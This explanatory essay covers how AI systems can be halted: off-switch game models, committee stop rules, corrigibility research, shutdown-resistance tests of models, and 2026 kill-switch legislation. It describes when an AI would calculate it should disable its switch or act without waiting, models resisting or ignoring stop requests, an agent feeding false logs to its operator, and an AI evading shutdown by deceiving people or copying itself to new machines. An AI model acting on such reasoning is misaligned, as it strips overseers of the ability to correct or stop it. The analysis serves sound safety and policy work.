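The calculations so far assume that the hospital agent halts once enough overseers vote to stop it. But an agent that can edit files and run commands might act before anyone votes, or disable the switch. It has more to gain by doing so if it expects the stop rule to let overseers block a lot of good work.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem with one AI, one human and one proposed action. The AI's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to them. It can act at once, which bypasses the human, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the AI off.

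Suppose the hospital agent proposes to delete a batch of old user accounts. The deletion is worth 1 if nobody uses the accounts and −4 if some doctors still need them, which the agent thinks is 10% likely. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. Waiting for a human who never makes mistakes has an expected value of 0.9, because that human allows the deletion if nobody uses the accounts and stops it if doctors still need them.

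Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even when the AI puts the chance of harm at only 1%, waiting is worth 0.99 and acting 0.95. But an AI that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and any chance that the human will wrongly stop it gives the AI a reason to disable the switch.

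Human error weakens the reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. A toddler who presses the off switch tells the car almost nothing about whether it is driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to offer one. If the AI's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is:

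σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π is the chance that the human allows the action, π′ is how fast that chance rises with the action's value, and E is the average over the AI's beliefs. P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty and with the human's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. A designer could increase the first term by making the AI more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the AI less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

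Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the bell curve and allowed any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Let q be the AI's estimate of the chance that the action is harmful, G the average gain if it is good, and L the average loss if it is bad. Let s be the chance that the human stops a good action and m the chance that the human allows a bad one. Then:

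value of acting = (1 − q)G − qL

value of waiting = (1 − q)(1 − s)G − qmL

Waiting is better than acting when the expected harm that the human prevents, q(1 − m)L, is greater than the expected benefit lost to false stops, (1 − q)sG.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken human as someone trying to make things worse. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't affect the formula, which depends only on the error rates. In Benavoli and colleagues' own model, the AI learns what the human wants from examples of the human's choices, and it also leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those wants.

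### Replacing the human with a committee

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the case of a second human for future work. But the formula uses only the chances of a false stop and a missed stop, so a committee's error rates can replace one person's. The table makes this substitution for the hospital's overseers, with the usual 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate. It is an illustration, not a published theorem, and it assumes that the AI knows these rates and that the overseers' errors are independent of each other and of the AI's.

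| Who decides | Value if the chance of harm is 10% | Value if it is 1% | Waiting beats acting if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI acts alone | 0.50 | 0.95 | |
| One overseer | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.5% |
| Any-single stop (1-of-3) | 0.77 | 0.85 | 3.5% |
| Quorum stop (2-of-3) | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.2% |
| Unanimous stop (3-of-3) | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.006% |

At a 10% chance of harm, the AI does better to wait under all three committee rules. At 1%, it has a reason to bypass its overseers only under any-single stop. Under that rule, the overseers would prevent about 0.04 of expected harm but block 14.3% of good actions, losing about 0.14 of expected benefit.

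Unanimous stop gives the AI the least reason to bypass it because it rarely interferes, but it also misses almost half of all dangers. An AI's willingness to accept a stop rule is therefore no evidence that the rule is safe.

The result for any-single stop is less bad than it looks, because the company should not have chosen that rule at these costs. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, a missed stop is four times as bad as a false one, and 2-of-3 is the better rule at that ratio. Any-single stop is right for the company only above a ratio of about 140, and an AI that weighed the costs the same way would already prefer waiting to acting from a ratio of about 14. More generally, the company's best rule can't do worse than having no stops, so an AI that agrees with the company about the odds, the costs and the overseers' error rates has no reason to bypass that rule.

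Problems arise when the company and the agent disagree about the chance of harm. Suppose both consider a missed stop 1,000 times as bad as a false one, so the company adopts any-single stop. The agent then checks its own work and puts the chance of harm at only 1 in 10,000. That is below the cutoff of about 1 in 7,000, so by its own estimate it should act alone. Under 2-of-3 the cutoff would be about 1 in 120,000, and the agent would still have reason to accept the stop. An overconfident AI, the kind that most needs someone to check it, could easily arrive at an estimate this low.

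A pause stage helps here too. Under the staged rule from the previous section, one vote pauses the agent and two votes after an inspection shut it down. If the inspection again raises detection to 95% and cuts false alarms to 1%, and a pause loses a tenth as much value as a shutdown, waiting is worth about 0.975 at a 1% chance of harm. Acting is worth 0.95, so waiting is better even though a single overseer can still interrupt the agent.

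### When the AI knows something its overseers don't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI may do best to avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

In their main example, an AI has code for deleting some files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. Neither knows what the other knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

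| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person does best to stop it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. But if the AI runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. The person can then also infer from the AI's waiting that the code is modern.

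Giving the human more information can make the AI wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan has the AI always wait. If the person sees the full number, the best plan has the AI run one of the two types of code without asking. Garber and colleagues show that letting the AI send longer messages can have the same effect. The result is reassuring only in the extreme case where the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, because some optimal plan then has it always wait.

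For the hospital, this supports giving the overseers the agent's complete records instead of a better summary, although overseers with only five minutes to read them won't know everything in them. Acting alone also produces the higher payoff in the file example, but it may not be harmless. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, and keeping the ability to say no could be one such part.

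### What the argument takes for granted

All these models assume that the AI shares human aims. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building an AI that tries to maximise a human's utility is a difficult open problem. An AI with some other goal would gain nothing from its overseers' knowledge of what people want.

Even an AI that shares human aims may not defer to its overseers. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons an uncertain AI might not: it might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that it would learn what people actually prefer. Ryan Carey, in work that *The Veto Variable* (2026) reviews, adds that an AI that is wrong about the human's values or rationality can resist correction. The hospital agent might, for instance, believe that each overseer raises false alarms in 20% of harmless cases instead of 5%. At a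 1% chance of harm, it would then value waiting under 2-of-3 at only 0.88, and would act alone.

A committee adds a further difficulty because its members may want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that serves several people with different interests. Impossibility theorems about voting apply in this setting, and each person may have a reason to mislead the AI about what they want. If the hospital's engineer votes against a halt because it could cause an outage, the agent could wrongly take the vote as evidence that its action is safe.

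The game also ends when the human decides, whereas a real agent might still ignore a stop order. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to stop changes the AI's situation. The request is evidence that something is wrong, and an AI that cares about human wishes may prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked, much as a dog drops food on command.

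The strength of that evidence depends on the stop rule. If the chance of harm is 1% before the order, a stop order raises it to 6.6% when any one overseer can issue it, about 56% when two of three must agree, and 98% when all three must agree. If carrying on gains 1 when it is harmless and loses 4 when it is harmful, it is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 20%. By its own calculation, the agent should therefore obey an order that required two or more votes and ignore one that required a single vote.

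### Obedience that doesn't depend on the overseers' accuracy

Many researchers would prefer an AI that doesn't make this calculation at all. They call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when doing so hinders their other goals.

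One proposal is to rank obedience above everything else. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the AI five scores. The first rewards waiting for the human and penalises both acting alone and switching itself off. The next three cover keeping the switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, and the last covers the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for disobedience. In this model the AI waits no matter how often the human is wrong or which of them has more information.

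Nayebi also proves that obedience and benefit are independent, so an AI can be perfectly corrigible and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that the human always stops the AI when the available evidence shows that continuing is worse than stopping, which real overseers won't always do. Nayebi acknowledges that the framework isn't ready to use with today's language models, because someone would first have to find a way to train the five scores into them.

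Thornley also proposed giving an AI no preference between futures in which it runs for different lengths of time, so that it has nothing to gain by surviving. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way to collect coins in small grid worlds. The agents learned to choose at random between short and long runs, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that such an agent would still choose at random if the longer run offered far more coins. A hospital might accept that loss for safety, but it would want to know the size of the loss.

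The two views lead to different advice about the stop rule. If the AI weighs whether to accept a stop, false stops waste good work and also weaken its reason to cooperate. This favours requiring a quorum or adding a pause stage, and giving the AI accurate information about its overseers' error rates. If the AI obeys regardless, the company can set the threshold based on its own costs, and can still let any single overseer stop the AI. But an obedient AI also obeys a compromised overseer, so the stop rule is the only protection against one.

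The AI also has to obey the result of the vote rather than any one overseer's request. If it halts whenever any overseer asks, a 2-of-3 rule in effect lets a single overseer stop it. The ban on preventing or causing a stop should cover attempts to persuade individual overseers too.

A company usually can't tell which kind of AI it has. It shouldn't raise the threshold just to keep a calculating AI cooperative, because a rule the AI never objects to may never stop it. The company should choose the rule by weighing its drawbacks and make sure that a halt doesn't need the AI's consent.

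### What current models do when told to stop

Tests of language models suggest that neither view describes them well. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for another problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

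Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad takes this as a sign that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance, and notes that nothing harmful was at stake in the task. That seems fair, but overseers may not have time to try several wordings in an emergency.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting stop requests into recorded programming work. The test used 150 tasks and sessions, with six kinds of request and ten insertion points per recording. The models could check a digital signature to confirm who had sent the request. They failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one.

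The signature check made a large difference. Without it, on the same set, Qwen's rate was 47.5% and Fable 5's was 23%. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake stop requests in files the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Without a way to check the sender, a model that ignores fakes may also ignore its real overseers.

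When models gave a reason for carrying on, they usually cited either doubt about the request or a wish to finish the task, though these may not have been their real reasons. Doubt about the sender is compatible with the off-switch game, since a forged order gives the AI no information about what the overseers know. But some models carried on after confirming the signature, which a corrigible AI would not do. In the recorded conversations with developers, about 61% of the failures to comply came after a successful check.

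These tests cover only what a model does once a request arrives. A model that had talked its operator out of sending one would have scored as fully compliant. The models were also pursuing tasks that someone had given them, and a model with a harmful goal of its own might resist more. Finally, the requests didn't come from a committee. A committee's request would need a signature proving that enough overseers had voted for it, because one overseer's signature doesn't prove that a 2-of-3 vote passed.

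Even modest rates of refusal matter if the off-switch works only by asking the agent to stop. When the agent obeys every order, a rule that lets any single overseer stop it fails in 0.8% of dangerous cases. If the agent ignored 11.7% of orders, the hospital would fail to halt it in 12.4% of dangerous cases, which is worse than a 2-of-3 rule with a switch that always works. The vote should therefore cut off the agent's credentials and servers directly, and the request should only give the agent a chance to finish tidily.

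## Who can order an AI stopped in 2026

The hospital agent's overseers have power over it because the company that runs it gave them votes. A government that wants to halt an AI against the company's wishes needs a law. As of early December 2026, the United States has no law written for that purpose, though Congress and California are considering several. The European Union has one, but it suits slow problems better than fast ones.

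### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, order a company to stop an AI system. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither of them could block an order or issue one.

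At the usual error rates, letting any two of the three officials order a stop would cut missed stops from 20% to 10.4% and false stops from 5% to 0.7%. Consultation may bring some of that improvement even when the advisers have no vote. But the president can dismiss all three officials, so a president determined to stop or protect a company's AI could probably control the outcome under either rule.

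The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down.
- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
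- The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

A stop that waited for ten deaths would come very late. The last two triggers can apply much earlier, but they are so broad that the hospital agent might meet one by collecting credentials without being told to. The main protection against false stops is therefore a requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident.

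The Secretary can order a covered company to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, or shut the whole system down, and the company must be able to do each of these. When the department writes the technical rules, it must also consider milder steps, such as slowing the AI, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version. It must also consider the risk that a stop would disrupt critical infrastructure. If the hospital agent ran on a large developer's model, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend only the hospitals' account.

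A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't, the request is refused, so a company can be turned down without an explanation. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

Reconsideration by the same official is a weak check, because whatever misled the Secretary the first time may do so again. It helps mainly when the company has new evidence. A court is more independent. If judges had the same error rates as the Secretary and lifted every order they doubted, keeping an AI off would in effect take two votes, and 36% of dangerous systems would run. Courts usually defer to agencies on questions of fact, so they would probably release fewer dangerous systems and leave more mistaken orders in place.

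The bill does not specify how long an order lasts or what a company must show before restarting, so the AI stays off until the Secretary or a court lifts the order. That is a sensible default for a dangerous system, but an official who has made a mistake must either admit it or defend the order in court.

### Gaps in the bill

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to two recent cases, OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models. The bill's text doesn't fit either case well.

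Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The bill, however, covers incidents outside testing and systems that companies offer to others. The government's lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, and that agents breaking into another company have left it. They would have more trouble arguing that the bill covers the model, because nobody was selling it.

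The bill allows a shutdown order only after a covered incident has happened. In the Anthropic case, the concern was what the models could do, which is not a covered incident. Some of the bill's supporters describe a wider power than the text grants. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, praises it for letting the government act on a credible risk of catastrophe, but the words "credible risk" appear only in the part about what a company's shutdown system should be able to do.

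A revenue test may create another gap. The bill covers only AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means one particular model, every new model is exempt in its first year. The Secretary could fix this when the department updates the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and every year after that.

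Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in about a week late, so under this deadline the Secretary might have heard about it three weeks after it happened.

Defying an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company with the minimum $500 million in revenue would owe all of it within 25 days. The department must offer a hearing before it imposes a fine. The bill also excuses violations that result from a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of finding it. Read literally, this exception could let a company whose off-switch failed in an emergency avoid the penalty by repairing it within that time.

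The bill is in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu wants to pass it before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass, someone will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then be fourth in the leadership of a Democratic House.

### Other plans in Congress

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Blocking a model before release is easier to justify than halting one in use, because no users, such as hospitals, depend on it yet. A mistaken block does less harm, so weaker evidence is enough. But a power limited to new releases could not stop an agent that starts to misbehave after months of working well. Also in September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard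 Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

In the House, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on November 19. It includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that this phrase calls for a judgement and doesn't describe anything measurable. The objection is fair, but Lieu's bill shows how hard it is to write a good measurable trigger, since its only numerical one comes too late.

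Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. He has declared AI a national emergency, though only the president has the power to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders plans to try again in January, when Democrats will have a Senate majority. Half of US adults said development should be paused in a September poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier. But an act of Congress normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, so the rule for stopping AI this way is close to unanimity. The broadest stop anyone has proposed therefore has the highest threshold, which may be reasonable given how much harm a mistaken pause of the whole field would do.

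### Stopping two models with an export law

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even though the federal government had no kill-switch law. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu attributes the order to the models' advanced hacking abilities and says the department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

Export law is an awkward tool for stopping an AI because it mostly concerns what foreigners may receive and has little to do with what may run at home. A company that can't reliably tell its foreign users from its domestic ones may have to withdraw a model from everyone to comply.

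This stop required only one department's vote. It may also have been subject to less court review than Lieu's bill would allow. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the department's export controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional.

Such an order is justified only if an ability alone is enough reason to stop a model. The argument for acting early is that by the time a model with strong hacking skills causes an incident, its users may have broken into thousands of systems. But people who repair software need the same skills, and a department that doesn't have to wait for an incident could stop almost any powerful model. The second objection seems more serious legally, because the next Secretary will inherit the precedent. A narrower order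 limiting the models' hacking functions to vetted users might have satisfied both sides, if Anthropic had a reliable way to do that.

### California's recommendations

California's safety law for the most powerful models, SB 53, requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state order a shutdown. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* asked for recommendations on closing such gaps. One topic was a "kill switch" for frontier models that an independent organisation would continually test.

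The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the main proposals. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful successors without human input.

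"The state" could mean the governor, an agency head or a commission, and each would make different mistakes. A statute would have to specify which one holds the power, what evidence counts as an emergency, and how to appeal. Until those details are set, nobody can estimate how often the state would stop an AI wrongly or fail to stop one when it should.

The independent tester would have no vote on whether to stop an AI, but it might do more good than an extra voter because it would test whether the switch works. It can't start soon, because Newsom's order gives the agency until May 1, 2027, to publish the criteria for approving such organisations. According to Bureau of AI, the governor-elect has promised to work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

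An earlier Californian ballot initiative, described in Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), would give the power to a new commission of seven appointed members with specified expertise. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state's legislature, the commission's powers would include issuing emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and, in limited circumstances, delaying a company's expansion of its AI's capabilities.

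Under California's general rules of interpretation, a power that a law gives jointly to three or more officials belongs to a majority of them unless the law specifies otherwise. That would make the commission a 4-of-7 panel. If its members judged independently with the usual error rates, it would miss 3.3% of dangers and falsely stop 0.02% of harmless systems. Both rates are far lower than a single official's, but seven commissioners reading the same briefing would not judge independently.

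### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that the people assigned to oversee them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. That provision does not require a second person to agree. The Act is stricter about acting on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must first confirm the match separately, although the law allows exceptions in policing and border control.

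In both cases, one person can prevent the AI from doing harm. Using the stop button takes one vote because the AI is already running, while confirming a match takes two because arresting or refusing somebody based on it is the dangerous act. The EU originally set August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of them to as late as December 2027.

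The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model where this is necessary and appropriate. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the measure in the EU's courts, but, as under Lieu's bill, the measure stays in force unless the court suspends it.

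The Commission formally decides by a majority of its 27 members, a 14-of-27 rule. It can delegate some kinds of decision to one member or a senior official, so in practice far fewer people could decide.

For other AI systems, each country's market regulator can act first. It gives the company up to 15 working days to correct the problem, and if that fails it can ban the system from its national market. If no other country and no one at the Commission objects within three months, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. One country's ban therefore spreads across the EU unless someone objects, much as one pull of Toyota's cord stops the line unless somebody solves the problem in time. Toyota's leader, however, has about a minute at most to respond, rather than three months. The EU process is a reasonable way to recall a faulty product, but it is too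 slow to stop an agent that can copy a database in ten minutes.

| Law or proposal | Who can order a stop | Votes needed | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | 1, after consulting two others | A covered incident has occurred | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Still to be settled | Serious and immediate danger | Outline |
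| California's recommendations | "The state" | Still to be settled | An emergency | Awaiting legislation |
| California's ballot initiative | Commission of seven | 4, unless it provides otherwise | Imminent catastrophic harm | Proposed in early 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 14 of 27, unless delegated | A stop is necessary and appropriate | In force |

### What companies have decided for themselves

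Until such laws pass, the company running an AI in the United States usually makes the first decision to stop it. In their public commitments, companies say more about whether people can stop a model than about how many people must agree to do so.

Microsoft says an authorised person should always be able to stop a model. This is an any-single stop, because any one of the people the company authorises can stop the model alone. At the usual false-alarm rate, ten such people would stop a harmless model in 40% of reviews, compared with 14.3% for three. A company that makes this promise should keep the list short or make stops easy to undo.

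Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts, whether an activity stops depends on how the safety, security and research teams reach a decision. If all three teams must be satisfied, one doubtful team is enough to stop the activity. If any one team can clear the alert for the others, the activity stops only when all three are worried. At the usual rates, the first rule misses 0.8% of dangers and the second misses 48.8%. Publishing a sensible time limit doesn't determine which rule applies, so the written procedure should specify it.

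### Several switches for one AI

Several unrelated bodies may soon be able to stop the same model, each under its own rule. Suppose the company running the hospital agent can stop it by a 2-of-3 vote, the Secretary of Homeland Security can order a stop alone, and California's commission of seven can also order one. Any one of the three bodies can halt the agent, so together they form an any-single stop, regardless of how each body makes its decision.

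If all the holders work at the usual rates, they falsely stop a harmless agent in 5.7% of reviews. The Secretary alone accounts for 5 of those 5.7 percentage points. The company's careful quorum and the commission's very careful one barely lower the overall rate, because neither can prevent a stop that somebody else orders. A legislature that wants fewer false stops should therefore look for the holder with the lowest threshold, since adding safeguards to the others would do little.

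The combined chance of a missed stop would be only 0.07%, but that assumes the three bodies learn about dangers independently. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary might learn of an incident only from the company's report, and the company may not file one if its staff have explained away the evidence.

The same arithmetic matters to the debate over whether federal AI law should override state law. Lieu has asked the industry whether it would rather have one federal regulator or fifty state ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. If each of the fifty states could order a nationwide stop and had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a harmless system would face a false stop in about 5% of reviews. But Lieu also opposes treating federal standards as a ceiling, so states could add their own stop powers under the kind of law he favours. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, originally barred states from adding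 several kinds of obligation, but according to its sponsors' November summary, it would keep more protective state laws.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a series of escalating responses. The developer or a cloud provider can revoke the AI's credentials, and the developer can shut down the model. If that fails, the operator of a data centre can shut down the building, network companies can disconnect it, and as a last resort a utility can cut the power. For an AI in one building, any of these may be enough. If copies are running in three buildings under different operators, all three operators must act, because one remaining copy can carry on the work.

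Any one of the same three operators can thus stop an AI that needs all three sites (an any-single stop), but all three must act to stop an AI that needs only one (a unanimous stop). Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could be running in more places, and those places are harder to see. Giving more people the power to stop an AI reduces missed stops only if each of them can reach every copy.

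### One official or several

One argument for giving a single official the power to stop an AI is that it makes responsibility clear. When several agencies can act, each may wait for the others, but Congress can hold a named Secretary to account for doing nothing. A Secretary may also have intelligence that no company or state can see, and the company has a commercial reason to keep its AI running.

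A commission that can vote by phone need not be slow, so speed is a weaker argument for relying on a single official than it seems. With the response times and absences assumed for the hospital's overseers, the fourth of seven commissioners answers after about 15 minutes on average, compared with 20 for one particular official. A lone official can't be reached 10% of the time, while a 4-of-7 panel lacks a quorum 0.3% of the time. A panel loses its speed advantage once its members start to debate, and the blockchain committees described earlier took longer than fixed groups of key holders.

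The main objection to giving one official this authority is that nobody else can make up for a bad one. A Secretary who wants a favour from a company can threaten its most valuable product, and one who is friendly with the company can overlook an incident. Congress would probably hear about the threat, since the bill requires a report after every order. But the bill requires no report when the Secretary decides against an order, so overlooking an incident would leave little trace. Requiring the Secretary to record refusals would take little effort.

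Others object to the switch itself. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that the Act would build a point of failure into banks, power grids and water systems, and the Washington Examiner op-ed takes much the same view. This worry about attackers applies whether one official or seven hold the power, but forcing a stop through a 4-of-7 panel means deceiving or corrupting four people instead of one.

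On balance, giving one official the power to stop an AI is reasonable for the first hours of an emergency but a poor choice for the weeks that follow. Lieu's bill gives the Secretary that power for both periods. A staged rule could let the Secretary stop an AI at once but end the order after a week unless the two officials who now only give advice agreed to continue it. That would still leave the decision inside one administration. A panel whose members the president can't easily dismiss would be more independent, but Congress would have to create it, and recent presidents have contested limits on their power to dismiss officials.

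### From an order to a halted AI

Colgan and colleagues conclude that most policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision. They argue that if a system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity quickly. If the companies involved won't act, the realistic route is through the courts, which takes time. Even if a court ordered the power cut, the system might keep running on backup generators, as data centres did in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection.

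Lieu's bill would also fail in their main scenario. A medium-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, creates credentials that nobody has listed, and sends the firm false logs. The firm presumably earns far less than $500 million from the agent, so the bill doesn't cover it. The bill would cover a large developer that supplied the model, but that developer doesn't control the adapted agent or the machines it runs on. The Secretary could issue an order the same day, but nobody would be both subject to the bill and able to carry out the order.

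A calculation supports the complaint that execution is neglected. Suppose an order to stop a dangerous AI succeeds half the time. A lone Secretary who catches 80% of dangers then stops 40% of them. Requiring two of three officials to agree raises this to about 45%, and even letting any one of the three order a stop can't raise it above 50%. If Congress left the Secretary in sole charge and made 90% of orders succeed, the figure would be 72%.

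The two problems are connected, though. Colgan and colleagues list four ways the earlier steps on their ladder can fail: the developer may be unwilling to act, the developer may be unable to act, the AI may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. They add that a capable AI could deliberately cause all four by persuading or deceiving the people who would otherwise order the shutdown. A high voting threshold gives it more time to do that. They also acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work, whoever has the authority to do it, if an AI can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order.
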